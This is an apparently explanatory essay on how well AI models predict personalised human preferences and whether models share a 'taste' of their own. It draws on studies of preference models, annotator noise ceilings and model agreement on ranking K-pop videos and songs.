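*PersRM-R1* (2025) reports that larger models were consistently better at personalised judgements, and that a specially trained model with 7 billion parameters scored about 94 per cent on two test sets. Both sets are collections of writing that researchers normally use to identify authors. A model can therefore do well on them by recognising a person's writing style, which is steadier and easier to check than what that person likes to read.

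Predictions are much worse when the labels are human ratings. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), small preference models trained on people's ratings of personalised answers reached a correlation of about 0.3 with those ratings, equivalent to a pairwise accuracy of about 60 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well without that training. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately, so a low noise ceiling may partly explain the weak correlation.

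The annotators, however, weren't the users the answers were personalised for. A model given information about the user therefore still lacks information about the annotator, whose ratings mix the user's needs with a guess about them. The paper says that, ideally, the users would judge the answers themselves.

We still lack an experiment that measures both how much information about the judge improves a model's predictions and how consistent the judge is. Suppose this information adds five points to the model's score. That is most of the possible gain if retests of the judge put the ceiling six points above the original score, but only a quarter of it if the ceiling is twenty points above.

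### Do models have a taste of their own?

When several unrelated models get about the same score, the labels may be limiting them all, or the models may share a taste that differs from people's. In *Understanding Machine Taste*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models agree with each other about K-pop. They had 28 versions of vision models compare 278 music videos by 14 girl groups, without sound, and six versions of audio models compare 373 songs. The models only compared works by the same group.

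The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which ranged from 0.47 to 0.77 for the videos and from 0.14 to 0.43 for the songs. These figures aren't directly comparable, because *W* depends on the number of judges. Completely unrelated rankings would give about 0.04 with 28 judges but 0.17 with six. We can convert *W* into the average correlation between two of the *m* judges:

average rank correlation = (*mW* − 1) / (*m* − 1)

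This gives 0.45 to 0.76 for the videos and −0.04 to 0.31 for the songs, so the difference is real and larger than it first appears. One audio model ranked "Hold On Tight", a song by the group aespa, second out of 30, while the version of that model that reasons before answering ranked it last.

The vision models agreed with each other more than people usually agree about art, but the comparison favors the models. Many of the 28 were different sizes or settings of the same few models, though models from different developers also agreed. They all received instructions to consider things like choreography, camera work and editing. Each model also judged every pair ten times, and pooling those verdicts removed much of its inconsistency.

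We don't know whether people would agree with the vision models, because nobody rated the same videos. For three of the groups, Wang, Pan and colleagues compared the models' joint ranking with YouTube views about a week after release. The correlations were 0.66, 0.41 and 0.36, and only the highest remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Views also depend on promotion and on how famous the group was at the time, so they are a poor measure of which video people think is best.

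If vision models share a taste, similar scores from nine models on the designers' choices are weak evidence of a noise ceiling. Checking whether the models make the same mistakes doesn't help much either. Models with a shared bias would be wrong on the same pairs, but perfect models would also all appear wrong on the same pairs if the labels for those pairs were flukes.

Researchers could separate these cases by showing a new group of similar judges the pairs on which nearly all the models disagree with the human label. If the original labels were flukes, most of the new judges should agree with the models. If the models share a taste that people lack, the new judges should mostly repeat the original labels. An even split would suggest that these pairs are close calls or that people's tastes differ, and asking the same judges again a week later would show which.
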